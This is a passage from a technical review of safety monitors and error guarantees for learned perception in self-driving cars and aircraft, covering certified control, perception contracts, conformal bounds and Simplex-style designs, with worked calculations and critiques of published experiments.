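That conclusion does not account for most of the lidar's work. The lidar does not know which 70 points the controller will choose, so it has to sign all 25,000. At the measured rate of 0.65 ms per 100 points, that would take about 160 ms, more than three times as long as the lidar has. These timings do not show that a lidar can sign its points fast enough, but it probably could with dedicated hardware, which could be much faster than a laptop.

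The lidar on the model car did not sign its data, because Richmond tested the signatures in a separate simulation. Jackson and colleagues also suggest giving the monitor its own sensor. The certificate would then only identify which points the monitor should look at, and the points themselves would not have to pass through the controller.

### Confetti and cables

The verified monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the part of the controller that filters snow and builds the certificate. An earlier monitor, which Jackson and colleagues described in 2020, had 82 lines. The later certificate must list the points in order, so the monitor no longer has to sort them and Python's sorting function is no longer in the trusted base. The rest of Python is still trusted, but Jackson and colleagues expect a real car to use a language better suited to verification.

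The researchers tested the earlier version on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car with a real lidar. In one test, they dropped paper confetti in front of the car to imitate snow. The controller filtered out the confetti, and the monitor accepted the certificate when there was enough free space ahead. In the other, they hung up plastic cables to represent fallen branches and altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered them out as snow. The missing points left too wide a gap in the lidar data, so the monitor rejected the certificate.

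The 2021 paper says the confetti test shows sensitivity and the cable test shows tolerance, but its own definitions imply the reverse. Accepting a safe action despite the confetti shows tolerance, and refusing an unsafe one because of the cables shows sensitivity. Richmond, who calls the two properties honesty and soundness, assigns the tests correctly. She describes the tests as two data points, and they do not give an error rate for either property.

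The monitor's tolerance also depends on the main controller. If a software error keeps the controller from producing a good certificate, the car stops even if the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but admit that this is a problem when stopping is risky. Certificates can take learned perception out of the trusted base for avoiding collisions, but the car still relies on it to avoid needless stops.

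### Was the snow filter necessary?

Comparing the checker's 32 lines with the controller's 2,162 exaggerates the gap between finding and checking, because all but 98 of the controller's lines are in general-purpose libraries.

The controller does not need to recognise snow. It can drop every point closer than $D$, because such a point makes the certificate fail whether it comes from a snowflake or a truck. The certificate passes if the remaining points are dense enough. If they are not, a snow filter cannot help, because it can only remove more points.

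A monitor connected directly to the lidar could also drop the close points, run the density check on the others and reach much the same decisions without a certificate. Richmond's version of the monitor already ignores points that are too close. Jackson and colleagues turned to certificates because they doubted that a monitor with simple perception could be verifiable, sensitive and tolerant, but their lidar check suggests that such a monitor could do about as well as certified control on this task. The certificate still reduces the number of points that the monitor has to process, but this only makes the check faster.

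Lane markings are a better test of the idea, because finding them in a camera image usually takes a neural network.

### Checking lane lines

Jackson and colleagues designed a second certificate to show that the controller has located the lane correctly. It contains a signed camera image, two curves for the left and right lane lines as seen from above, and the numbers for converting that view to the camera's view. It can also contain brightness thresholds for picking out the lane markings.

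The monitor begins with the shape of the lane. The two curves have to be roughly parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet on a US freeway. It then checks whether the curves match markings in the image:

1. It picks out edges and bright areas in the image.
2. It converts the proposed curves to the camera's view.
3. It makes a thin template in the shape of each curve, with negative values on both sides so that a broad bright patch scores badly.
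4. It slides the template across the image and measures the match at each position. The curve passes if the best match is at the proposed position and is strong enough.

None of these steps involves machine learning. The monitor's vision checks took 325 lines of code, including library calls, compared with 1,072 for a basic lane finder on the model car. The difference is larger for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that finds lanes with a neural network of about 26 convolutional and 7 fully connected layers. Jackson and colleagues have not formally verified the lane monitor.

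They tried it on recorded drives with openpilot, including some on city streets and one on a rainy night. The monitor caught several mistakes in openpilot's lane lines, and openpilot corrected each one by itself within a few seconds. The monitor also rejected every wrong lane line in the tests on the model car, where misplaced strips of tape caused the lane finder to make mistakes.

The monitor also withheld approval when the evidence was poor. Cars queuing at a traffic light sometimes hid the markings, and in one case a line was so faded that the match fell below the threshold. Jackson and colleagues argue that certified control only exposes an existing problem, and that designers who are willing to rely on faded lines can lower the threshold. That is fair, but a lower threshold also makes it easier for a wrong line to pass. They also suggest that a production car might need better road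 markings.

Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, and a car at 15 m/s travels 2.7 m in that time. Jackson and colleagues accept that this is too slow for a real car and expect better code to fix it.

The lane certificate also relies on the controller to supply the conversion between the two views, and the monitor does not check this conversion. With a suitably wrong conversion, almost any two straight lines in an image can appear parallel and 12 feet apart when seen from above. A controller that mistook the top of a guardrail for a lane marking could then pass both tests. An accidental error is unlikely to produce such a conversion, but a guarantee that holds for every possible controller would need a conversion that the monitor can check or calculate itself.

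For this certificate, the researchers did implement signatures, using stored dashcam images in place of a live camera. They wrote four malicious controllers, which sent wrong lane lines, altered images or times, old images, or nothing. The monitor detected all four. It stopped the car if no certificate arrived for 0.8 seconds, and at 15 m/s the car would travel 12 m in that time. The minimum distance in a lidar certificate would have to allow for any such delay.

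The sensor, controller, monitor and actuators ran in separate software containers on one computer. Containers share an operating system, which is therefore part of the trusted base. Jackson and colleagues considered stronger isolation, including separate hardware, but chose containers for speed and portability.

### Lines that are not on the road

A bright line in a camera image could be paint or sunlight, so the image does not provide the same physical evidence as a lidar point. Jackson and colleagues found a dashcam video in which a Tesla on Autopilot nearly hit a concrete barrier, presumably because its software took a reflection along the barrier for a lane line. Their shape test rejected the lines in that image, but a different reflection could pass both tests.

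They therefore designed a certificate that combines camera and lidar data. The controller adds lidar points that lie on the proposed lane lines, and the monitor checks that these points are on the ground. To test it, they put one strip of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform, so that the two looked like a normal lane from the car. The monitor rejected the lane because the lidar points on the raised tape were too high.

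This check requires the monitor to have the position of the ground. The controller found it by repeatedly picking three lidar points at random, calculating the plane through them and counting how many other points were close to it. It kept the plane with the most points close to it, if that plane was low and nearly level. But it gave the monitor no evidence that this plane was the ground. If the controller had chosen a plane through the raised tape, the check could have passed. The ground-finding algorithm therefore remained in the trusted base.

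Richmond also designed a certificate for the ground. It contains a line of points from the lidar's lowest row, which should hit the road near the car, and a dense patch of points from elsewhere on the proposed ground plane. The line and the separate patch are enough to determine a plane. The monitor checks that both lie on the proposed plane, that it is low and nearly level, and that the patch is dense enough. A controller could still pass with a false plane if there were a suitable surface, such as a slanted billboard on a truck ahead, but Richmond considers this unlikely to last more than a moment.

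Richmond tried this certificate on a single lidar scan, where the monitor accepted a correct version and rejected two faulty ones. Checking a valid certificate took about a millisecond, but generating one sometimes took more than 20 seconds, which is far too long for a moving car. The method also assumes that the road is flat, and she acknowledges that on a flat road it is unclear what the method adds to a fixed plane calculated from the lidar's mounting height.

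### Certificates for moving objects

The original lidar certificate treats everything ahead as stationary. Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, extended it to traffic. Their controller divides the lidar points into sets, one for each object, and gives every set a velocity. It also labels the sets that belong to the ground. The monitor applies five checks:

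- The points of each object are close enough together to belong to one thing.
- Their velocities agree with the velocity given for the object.
- Every cell of a grid in front of the car contains at least one point.
- Points labelled as ground are at ground level.
- No object is within the stopping distance, calculated from its velocity and the car's.

The monitor can then approve following a moving car at a distance that would be too short behind a stationary one. The first two checks are meant to catch a controller that has merged separate things, such as a pedestrian and a car, into one object. The monitor cannot detect when the controller mistakenly splits one object into several.

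For the velocity check, Guajardo and colleagues assume that each signed point includes a velocity in three dimensions. An ordinary lidar, which times reflected pulses, measures only distance, so a car would need either software that calculates velocities from successive scans or another kind of sensor. If the monitor relied on that software, the software would become part of the trusted base.

Guajardo and colleagues tried the monitor in the CARLA driving simulator. They list four scenarios but show the outcome of only one, based on the Tempe crash. The controller had separated the objects correctly, but the bicycle was too close for the car's speed, so the monitor would have braked. They also report that the check can fail on a surface at a sharp angle to the laser beams, because neighbouring points on one object may be far apart there. The design does not yet account for noise or missing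 points.

Their grid check also counts some missing readings as evidence. They state the principle that a certificate should rely on the presence of readings and never on their absence. But the grid check needs a point in every cell, and many beams on an open road hit nothing within range, so they let the controller include such a beam as a point at infinite distance.

Without this change, the original certificate would run into difficulty on a flat, empty road. If a lidar is mounted 2 m above the ground, a beam that passes 1.5 m above the road at distance $D$ reaches the road at $4D$. For $D = 20$ m this is 80 m, within the range of a 100 m lidar. A car needs 96 m to stop from 70 mph, and for $D = 96$ m the beam reaches the road at 384 m. With a 100 m lidar, the controller could not certify an empty motorway, and the car would have to slow down or stop.

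Treating a beam that does not return as free space solves that problem, but a black or mirror-like truck can also prevent a return, and so can fog. A monitor that does this no longer stops automatically in fog, so it needs a trusted fog measurement, as Perception Simplex does, or a lidar with a much longer range.

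## Can learned outputs be used without being fully trusted?

In certified control, the monitor had no good way to check some of the information it needed, such as the result of the ground-finding algorithm, so that algorithm stayed in the trusted base. In such cases, a designer can use a learned output but trust only a limited claim about it, such as "this distance is never wrong by more than 5 m". The trusted base then includes that claim instead of the whole network. This is worthwhile only if the claim is strong enough to keep the car safe and is better supported by evidence than the network as a whole.

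### A distance that may be wrong by 5 m

Suppose the perception system estimates that the stalled truck is 30 m ahead, and the car can brake at 7.5 m/s². If the estimate is exact, the car can stop in time from any speed up to $\sqrt{2 \times 7.5 \times 30} = 21.2$ m/s. If the estimate may be wrong by 5 m, the truck could be only 25 m away, and the limit falls to 19.4 m/s. The same 5 m margin lowers the limit more at short range. When the estimate is 10 m, the limit falls from 12.2 to 8.7 m/s, and when the estimate is 5 m, the car must already have stopped.

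Dean and colleagues build this kind of margin into a safety filter. An ordinary control barrier function requires $\dot h \ge -\kappa(h)$ at the true state. Their measurement-robust version has only an estimate $\hat x$, which may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, and requires

$$\dot h(\hat x, u) - \epsilon\,(L_1 + L_2 + L_3\|u\|) \ge -\kappa(h(\hat x)).$$

Here $\dot h(\hat x, u)$ is the rate at which $h$ would change under the command $u$ if the estimate were correct. The constants limit how much the terms of the condition can differ between neighbouring states. $L_1$ applies to the part of $\dot h$ that does not depend on the command, $L_3$ to the part that does, and $L_2$ to $\kappa(h)$. A wrong estimate can therefore distort the condition by at most the subtracted term.

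For the truck, $h = d - v^2/2b$. If the car measures its own speed accurately, only $d$ is uncertain, and $d$ does not appear in $\dot h$, so $L_1 = L_3 = 0$. With $\kappa(h) = kh$, $L_2$ equals $k$ and the condition becomes

$$\dot h \ge -k\left(\hat d - \epsilon - \frac{v^2}{2b}\right).$$

The filter simply treats the truck as $\epsilon$ closer than reported, just as in the braking example.

If $\epsilon$ is too large, no command satisfies the condition. Designers often let the filter violate it slightly then, which gives up the strict guarantee. Dean and colleagues also calculate, for each state, the largest error at which a permissible command is guaranteed to exist. Engineers can use this as a target for the perception system and to decide where to collect more training data. In their error model, part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of nearby training examples,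 so halving that part requires four times as many examples.

Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled, self-balancing vehicle. A model trained on 800 camera images estimated its position and tilt. The Segway left its safe range of tilt with an ordinary filter but stayed within it with the robust filter, which was set for errors of up to 0.2. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, so strictly speaking the theorem did not cover that run. The excess was harmless, but it shows where the guarantee is weak. The filter needs an error limit that holds every time, whereas learning theory, as Dean and colleagues acknowledge, mostly deals with average errors.

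### Why a missed truck escapes the bound

If the perception system misses a truck, the filter has no distance estimate to apply a margin to. The designer could treat an empty list as a reading of 100 m, the range of the lidar. If the truck is 14 m away, the error is 86 m. A margin of 86 m would cover this truck, but the car would have to drive on an empty road as if something were 14 m ahead, and the margin would still be too small for a missed truck 5 m away. To cover every possible miss, the margin would have to be the full 100 m, and the car could never move.

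The theory does not cover this case because Dean and colleagues assume that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state, which is false if a truck in fog and an empty road return the same data. They also assume that the estimate changes smoothly with the measurement, but a detector can report a truck in one frame and nothing in the next.

A different kind of claim would cover missed obstacles, such as "the perception system reports every truck within 40 m". An empty list would then mean that the nearest truck is at least 40 m away, and the safe speed would be 24.5 m/s. The detectability model in Perception Simplex is a claim of this kind, and it is supported by a proof because the algorithm is simple geometry. A similar claim about a neural network would have to be supported by tests.

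### Perception contracts

How much error a machine can tolerate usually depends on where it is. An aircraft 2 km from the runway can tolerate a larger position error than one about to touch down. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign therefore uses perception contracts, which set different error limits for different states. Nautilus explains the idea with a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 mph. A driver can still avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 mph below the speed limit.

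Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract as a function $M$ that gives, for each true state $x$, a set $M(x)$ of permitted outputs. If the truck is $d$ metres away, for example, $M(d)$ could be every reading from $d-5$ to $d+5$. The contract has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment that the contract covers, the real perception system's output is in $M(x)$.
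- **Correctness:** the machine stays safe if its controller receives any outputs that $M$ permits.

If both hold, and the contract covers every state the machine can reach, the machine is safe. The proof of correctness does not require examining the network, because it holds for every output a conforming network could produce.

Mitra's group first applied contracts to keeping a car in its lane. They built the contract from data and used program analysis to prove that the car will stay in its lane if its perception conforms to the contract. They could check conformance only by testing.

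Li and colleagues then applied the method to a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. It starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and angle. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway.

The algorithm also searches for the lighting conditions in which the contract holds. It fits a contract to sample images and calculates every position the aircraft could reach under that contract. If any of those positions are outside the boxes, it divides the starting positions into smaller groups, drops some of the lighting conditions and repeats the process. It returns either a contract and a list of acceptable conditions, or a set of starting positions and conditions for which it predicts failure.

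For one set of starting positions, the algorithm found a contract after 12 rounds. One of the excluded conditions would have been hard to guess. In nearly normal daylight, the sun at certain angles made the runway too bright for the network to find the points, although sun at the same angles helped when the general light was dim. All 30 simulated landings in the accepted conditions stayed inside the boxes, while 8 of 10 in the excluded conditions did not. For another set of starting positions, the algorithm predicted failure, and all 30 simulated landings failed.

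So the method is good at finding conditions in which an aircraft should not land by camera, but it gives weaker support for the claim that landing is safe in the others. The proof of correctness holds only if every output conforms, but Li and colleagues aimed for 90% and measured 92.4%. In the 30 successful landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 outputs conformed, leaving an average of 14 per landing that the proof did not cover. The aircraft landed successfully anyway, but the contract does not explain why. On their own, 30 landings without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, at 99% confidence.

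The results for a racing drone were similar. Its contract covered light and fog levels close to normal, and only 72.4% of the sampled outputs conformed. The drone still completed all 20 simulated flights in the accepted conditions, but it failed 19 of 20 outside them.

If a contract holds only in certain light, the aircraft must also measure the light. The component that does this becomes part of the trusted base, like the fog measurement in Perception Simplex.

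The landing contract also covers only the aircraft's position and angle. In the Nautilus article, reprinted from Quanta Magazine's blog, Dragos Margineantu of Boeing said that landing involves aligning the aircraft with the runway and checking that the runway is clear of obstacles, and that Boeing was working with Mitra on guarantees for both. Alignment suits such a contract because there is always a position to estimate. An undetected vehicle on the runway raises the same difficulty as the missed truck. The general definition could handle it, since $M(x)$ could include "nothing reported" only for distant vehicles, but Li and colleagues use sets defined by a central value and a radius.

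### Statistical bounds

Li and colleagues measured conformance on the same samples they had used to fit the contract. The inequality they used to turn 92.4% into a guarantee requires the contract to be fixed before sampling. With 40,000 samples the resulting error is probably small, but conformal prediction avoids the problem by setting the bound with separate calibration data.

Suppose engineers record the errors in 99 distance estimates that played no part in training and sort them by size. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The probability that it exceeds the 95th smallest recorded error is therefore at most 5%. If the 95th smallest is 5 m, the next error will be no more than 5 m with a probability of at least 95%. The engineers don't need to know anything about the network or the shape of the error distribution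 to calculate this bound.

With a 95% bound, 5% of estimates can still have errors larger than the bound. At ten estimates a second, that is one every two seconds on average. The bound can also hide missed obstacles. If the network misses 2% of trucks and each miss counts as an infinite error, the 95% bound may still be 5 m, because the misses fall within the 5% of errors allowed to exceed it. A 99% bound would be infinite, because only 1% of errors may exceed it.

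Counting whole journeys instead of single estimates gives a more useful guarantee. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, uses such a bound for a safety filter that relies on predictions about people. Engineers simulate $N$ runs from random starting states and count the $k$ runs that end in a safety failure. They can claim a failure rate of at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\beta$, if

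$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i} \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ failures or fewer if the true failure rate were $\varepsilon$. To show with 99% confidence that the rate is at most one in a thousand, engineers need about 4,600 runs without a failure, close to the 5,000 tests in Jackson's example. Conformal prediction therefore still requires extensive testing.

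In Hu's simulation, a car meets a person crossing the road and must infer whether the person is walking or riding a Segway. A program trained to keep the car uncertain controls the person's movements. A standard conformal method responds to the resulting failures by shrinking the set of permitted states everywhere. Hu instead verifies and uses the filter only where the car's inference should be reliable, and reports that this makes it much less restrictive. The trusted base must then include whatever decides that the inference is reliable.

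All of these guarantees assume that the conditions of use resemble the calibration data. If engineers calibrate a distance estimate in a dry summer, they have no error bound for snow, however many samples they have. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their contracts. A designer can recalibrate for snow, but the car must first detect that conditions have changed.

### Verifying the network during operation

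In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) calculate a new bound for every image instead of relying on an earlier one. They aim to protect a machine against an attacker who makes small changes to its camera images, and they assume that the attacker can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$.

For each image, a verification tool called CROWN calculates a range that is certain to contain the network's estimate for the unaltered image. GUARDIAN widens this range by $e$, the network's largest error on unaltered images, which gives a box of possible true states. It approves the controller's command if the command is safe for every state in the box. Otherwise it chooses the command with the best worst-case outcome.

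Rober and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s along a runway 20 m wide. Changes of at most 0.021 to each pixel value steered an unprotected aircraft off the runway. With GUARDIAN, the aircraft stayed on the runway, as did all 100,000 simulated paths consistent with the altered images. Each step took about 0.03 seconds, fast enough for a controller that acts ten times a second.

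For part of the journey, the box of possible positions extended beyond the runway's edge, so no command could be safe for the whole box. GUARDIAN commanded a full right turn, which moved every position in the box in the safe direction. The proof requires such a direction to exist. It does when a car brakes behind a stalled truck, because braking harder is safer wherever the truck is, but it may not when the car steers around the truck, because the safe side could be the left for some positions in the box and the right for others.

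Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with Dean and colleagues' method on a system with a single state variable. With a measurement error of 0.1, both methods kept the system safe, but GUARDIAN let it get closer to the boundary. With an error of 0.2, Dean and colleagues' method found no command that met its condition, but GUARDIAN still kept the system safe. Dean and colleagues did not design their method for attacks, and one very simple example does not show how the two would compare in a car.

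The images in the taxiing test had only 8 × 16 pixels, which avoided the problem of scaling verification to full-size networks. The main limitation is the claim about $e$, and it would remain with larger images. A robustness proof cannot establish that the original estimate was right, and Rober and colleagues leave $e$ to a calibration stage after training. If the network confuses a taxiway with the runway in an unaltered image, the whole box is in the wrong place. The trusted base therefore contains the verification tool, a model of how the aircraft moves, the limit on the attacker, and the same kind of tested error bound that the other methods need.

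### Acting on the riskiest possibility

A perception contract goes from the true state to the possible outputs, but a moving car has only the output. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, also from Mitra's group, runs the contract backwards. For an output $y$, it finds every state that could have produced it:

$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\}.$$

The controller acts as if the riskiest state consistent with the reading and its error bound were the true one. If the perception system reads the distance to a truck as 30 m and may be wrong by up to 5 m, the truck is between 25 and 35 m away, so the controller brakes as if it were at 25 m. This is safe as long as an action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

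The researchers tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator on a car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. One neural network detected the vehicle and another found the lane. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but with the networks it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. In the other 45, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and increased the average journey time by only 2.8%.

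The researchers attribute the other 12 failures to outputs that did not conform to the contract. The results also depended heavily on the steering controller. The correction rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 with another, and only 6 with the third. Conformance could still explain this difference, because different controllers take the car into different states, but the 73% success rate measures the performance of the whole car, not the correction alone.

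The method also puts a new neural network into the trusted base. Calculating $M^{-1}$ exactly was too hard, so the researchers trained a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of answers instead of one, on 5,000 examples from three hours of simulated driving. On new data, its range contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the safety theorem requires 100%. With three hidden layers of at most 128 units, this network is far smaller than the ones it corrects and would be easier to analyse, but like them it has no specification.

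### Asking the planner to try again

The methods described so far make the controller more cautious when perception is uncertain. Synergistic Simplex, by Bansal and colleagues, has nearly the opposite aim. It starts from Perception Simplex, which already has a verifiable obstacle detector, and uses learned outputs to make that system less cautious.

In Perception Simplex, the monitor stops the car as soon as it detects a dangerous obstacle that the learned perception has missed. In Synergistic Simplex, the monitor first sends the obstacle's position to the learned planner and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it satisfies the verified limits and brakes otherwise.

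The planner does not need to be trusted here, because the safety layer checks every plan. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action always satisfies the safety limits if the check is sound, braking is safe in the car's current state, and the obstacle detector is working within its proven range. The proof covers the three possible outcomes. The car follows the original plan or a new plan, either of which must pass the check, or it brakes, which is safe by assumption.

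The theorem covers one decision at a time. Bansal and colleagues require braking to leave the car able to brake safely at the next step, but do not explicitly require this of an approved plan. A plan could therefore pass the check and still leave the car with no safe option at the next step, unless the limits also rule that out, as the recovery region does in Simplex. The published algorithm also sets no deadline for the new plan. If the planner takes 0.2 seconds, a car moving at 15 m/s loses 3 m of the distance it has to stop.

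In the nuPlan simulator, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs (74%) despite an undetected obstacle in its lane. Bansal and colleagues compare this with their tests in CARLA, where every protected car stopped permanently, but those tests used a different driving system that could not accept limits from outside. They also do not report how often the nuPlan car would have finished without the requests to replan, so the effect of those requests is unknown. The nuPlan runs do show that a car can sometimes get past an obstacle if its planner reacts early enough.

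### Which learned outputs may the monitor use?

Synergistic Simplex also passes information from the learned layer to the monitor. This is riskier, because a fault in the learned layer could affect the monitor that is supposed to catch it. Bansal and colleagues analyse this risk with a graph in which each arrow means that a fault in one function can spread to another with some probability. They assume that the graph has no loops and that every path ends at the same function, such as the final planner. They then classify learned functions by their position relative to the learned obstacle detector.

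**Upstream functions**, such as a program that removes snow from the lidar data, feed the obstacle detector. If the program deletes the truck's points, the learned detector misses the truck, and a monitor that used the same cleaned data could miss it too. Perception Simplex rules out this double failure because its monitor does not use the program's output. Bansal and colleagues prove that using that output in the monitor would make the failure possible, so they prohibit doing so.

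Downstream functions use the obstacle detector's output, so sending their results back to the monitor would create a loop, which the analysis cannot handle. Bansal and colleagues exclude these functions too and leave them for future work.

**Independent functions** have no path of arrows to or from the obstacle detector. Bansal and colleagues let the monitor use these functions, giving lane detection as an example. They prove that if the lanes are correct and only the learned obstacle detector fails, the probability of an unsafe result is still zero, as in Perception Simplex.

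They also calculate what happens if both functions fail. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane fault makes the final plan unsafe, $f_2$ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane fault disables the monitor's obstacle check. The probabilities of a safe result for Perception Simplex, Synergistic Simplex and a car with no monitor are, in that order,

$$1-f_1 \;\ge\; (1-f_1)(1-f_2 f_3) \;\ge\; (1-f_1)(1-f_2).$$

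For example, with $f_1 = 0.5$, $f_2 = 0.8$ and $f_3 = 0.5$, they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Using the lanes gives up part of the monitor's protection.

In return, the car brakes less often. Perception Simplex may stop for an obstacle that is only close to the car's path. With lane information, the monitor brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in neighbouring lanes, and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues tested this in CARLA with stationary obstacles, clear weather and no traffic, and ran each combination ten times. They simulated a missed obstacle by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road.

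| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lanes | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

None of the cars hit the obstacle in the next lane. The improvement from one completed route to seven is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs. Both protected cars were still much slower than the unprotected one.

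### Are lanes and obstacles really independent?

The driving system in these tests, TransFuser++, is a single end-to-end network that takes camera and lidar data and outputs both lanes and obstacles. Bansal and colleagues count the two outputs as independent because neither is an input to the other, but this does not mean that the outputs fail independently.

Suppose the obstacle detector and the lane detector share some layers of the network. The monitor is not allowed to use these layers directly, because they are upstream of the obstacle detector. But it does use the lane detector's output, so a fault in the shared layers can still reach it. Bansal and colleagues' rule for upstream functions exists to prevent this, but their definition of independence allows it.

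The theorem about independent functions remains true, because it applies only when the lanes are correct. But shared causes affect how often the lanes are wrong when the learned detector misses an obstacle. Suppose each of these failures occurs 1% of the time. They would occur together in 1 in 10,000 cases if they were statistically independent, but in 1 in 200 if half of the missed obstacles coincided with a lane error.

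There is some evidence that a shared cause can make two learned outputs fail together. In the tests of *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, rain and fog degraded the estimates of both the lane and the vehicle ahead, even though they came from separate networks. In the fatal crash at Mountain View, the Tesla left its lane and also failed to detect the crash attenuator in front of it. This shows that the two failures can happen together, though one crash cannot establish a common cause. Bansal and colleagues' experiments could not reveal a shared cause because they assumed correct lanes and working sensors, and injected the fault into the driving commands, after the point where the two outputs separate. A better test would corrupt the camera image or the shared layers and count how often both outputs fail.

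Bansal and colleagues reply that a self-driving car needs correct lanes anyway, just as it needs working brakes, so using them in the monitor adds no new kind of failure. But each requirement has its own trusted base. Both designs need lane detection to stay in the lane, but Perception Simplex doesn't need it to stop for a missed truck, because its monitor treats every nearby obstacle the same way. In Synergistic Simplex, a lane error that places the truck in the next lane can make the monitor release the throttle when it should brake. The comparison with brakes is also weak, because engineers can test brakes against a clear specification, whereas the lane detector is a neural network. Bansal and colleagues call lane detection comparatively mature but give no error rate.

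The design could rely on a weaker assumption than "the lanes are correct". Only errors that wrongly place an obstacle outside the car's lane are dangerous, so the monitor could widen the lane by the largest expected error, as in the braking example. That would cover a line that is 20 cm out of place, but not a guardrail that the network has mistaken for a lane marking. Jackson and colleagues' lane check could catch some of those larger errors if it were faster and had a trusted conversion between the camera's view and the road. If faded or hidden markings made the check fail, the monitor could go back to treating every nearby obstacle as dangerous.

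## Which dangers can a simple monitor not check?

Lane lines are harder to check than trucks. Lidar can show that no large solid object stands in the next 20 m of road, but a painted line blocks nothing and matters only because of traffic law. Whether a simple monitor can check for a danger therefore depends on the evidence needed to rule it out.

### Solid objects, rules and intentions

A monitor can use geometry alone to check for a stalled truck, because the danger is solid matter in the car's path, but not for a red light, since a lidar returns the same points whether the light is red or green. A camera can distinguish the colours, but the monitor would also have to find the light in the image and work out which lane it controls. A police officer's gesture is even harder to check. An officer's raised arm can require traffic to stop at a green light, but the same movement from someone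 hailing a taxi does not.

A simple monitor cannot rule out that a child at the roadside will run into the road. It can measure exactly where the child is standing, but no measurement can show that the child will stay there.

Asking the main controller for a certificate does not solve this. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that certified control needs checking an answer to be easier than finding it. Their example is graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. To show that two graphs have the same structure, a program can supply a matching between their points, which is easy to check. The obvious way to check that two graphs differ is to try every matching, and two graphs of 20 points have more than $10^{18}$. Randomised checks can still give high confidence for graphs, but there is no comparable check for a child's intentions. To prove that nobody will run into the road, a controller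 would have to rule out every movement that anyone nearby could make.

Most of these dangers end in a collision, so a geometric monitor may still be able to prevent harm at the last moment. If the car runs a red light, for example, the monitor can brake for a vehicle crossing in front. But a vehicle crossing at 15 m/s covers 30 m in the 2 s the car needs to stop, and buildings at a junction often hide vehicles that far to the side.

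### Hard cases for geometry

A geometric check can fail even on solid objects. Jackson and colleagues note that a paper bag and a falling rock can leave the same hole in a lidar certificate. The monitor rejects both certificates, which is the safe response to a rock but makes the car brake hard for a bag. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that use large pretrained models, that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass uncertain. A robot arm can push the object gently to learn more, but a car travelling at 15 m/s cannot.

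A thin cable causes the opposite error. The certificate rules out only obstacles that have both a minimum width and a minimum height, so it can pass when a cable 1 cm thick hangs across the road. It can also miss tall, thin objects and leaning ones. Horizontal cables are harder to detect because they can hang between two lidar beams, which were 11 cm apart at 20 m in the earlier example.

A hole in the road blocks no laser pulses, so a lidar certificate can also pass with a hole directly ahead. The slope test in Perception Simplex may detect the hole because the far wall is a vertical surface, but the test's proof does not cover holes. Suppose the lidar is 2 m above the road and the hole is 1 m long and 30 cm deep. From 20 m away, only the top 10 cm of the far wall is visible, so at most one beam hits it, which may not be enough to detect the hole. Two beams are certain to hit the wall only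 when the hole is within about 13 m, but a car at 15 m/s needs 15 m to stop.

Floodwater may reflect lidar pulses away, so the sensor receives nothing, or its surface may return them as a flat road would. Neither result gives the water's depth. A monitor could require lidar points from level ground before letting the car continue. This rule would stop the car for many holes and mirror-like water, but not for a flood whose surface returned the pulses.

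### What could an unclassified object do?

The theorem behind Perception Simplex covers only stationary obstacles. For a moving obstacle, Bansal and colleagues use its measured position and velocity, and a limit on its acceleration, to calculate where it could go while the car stops.

If an obstacle could approach the car head-on at speed $w$, the car must detect it at a distance of at least

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + \frac{wv}{b},$$

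where the second term is how far the obstacle travels while the car stops. With the guaranteed detection distance of 21 m from the earlier example, the car's speed limit was 17.7 m/s for a stationary obstacle. It falls to about 15 m/s if the obstacle can approach at 3 m/s, and to about 8 m/s (30 km/h) for an oncoming vehicle at 15 m/s.

Objects beside the road are a bigger problem. A car at 15 m/s that brakes at 7.5 m/s² stops in 2 s, and an object that can move at 3 m/s can cover 6 m in that time. A worst-case monitor must therefore brake for any such object within 6 m of the path near the point where the car would stop, and within a shorter distance at points the car would pass sooner. This zone would include most people on the pavement of an ordinary street.

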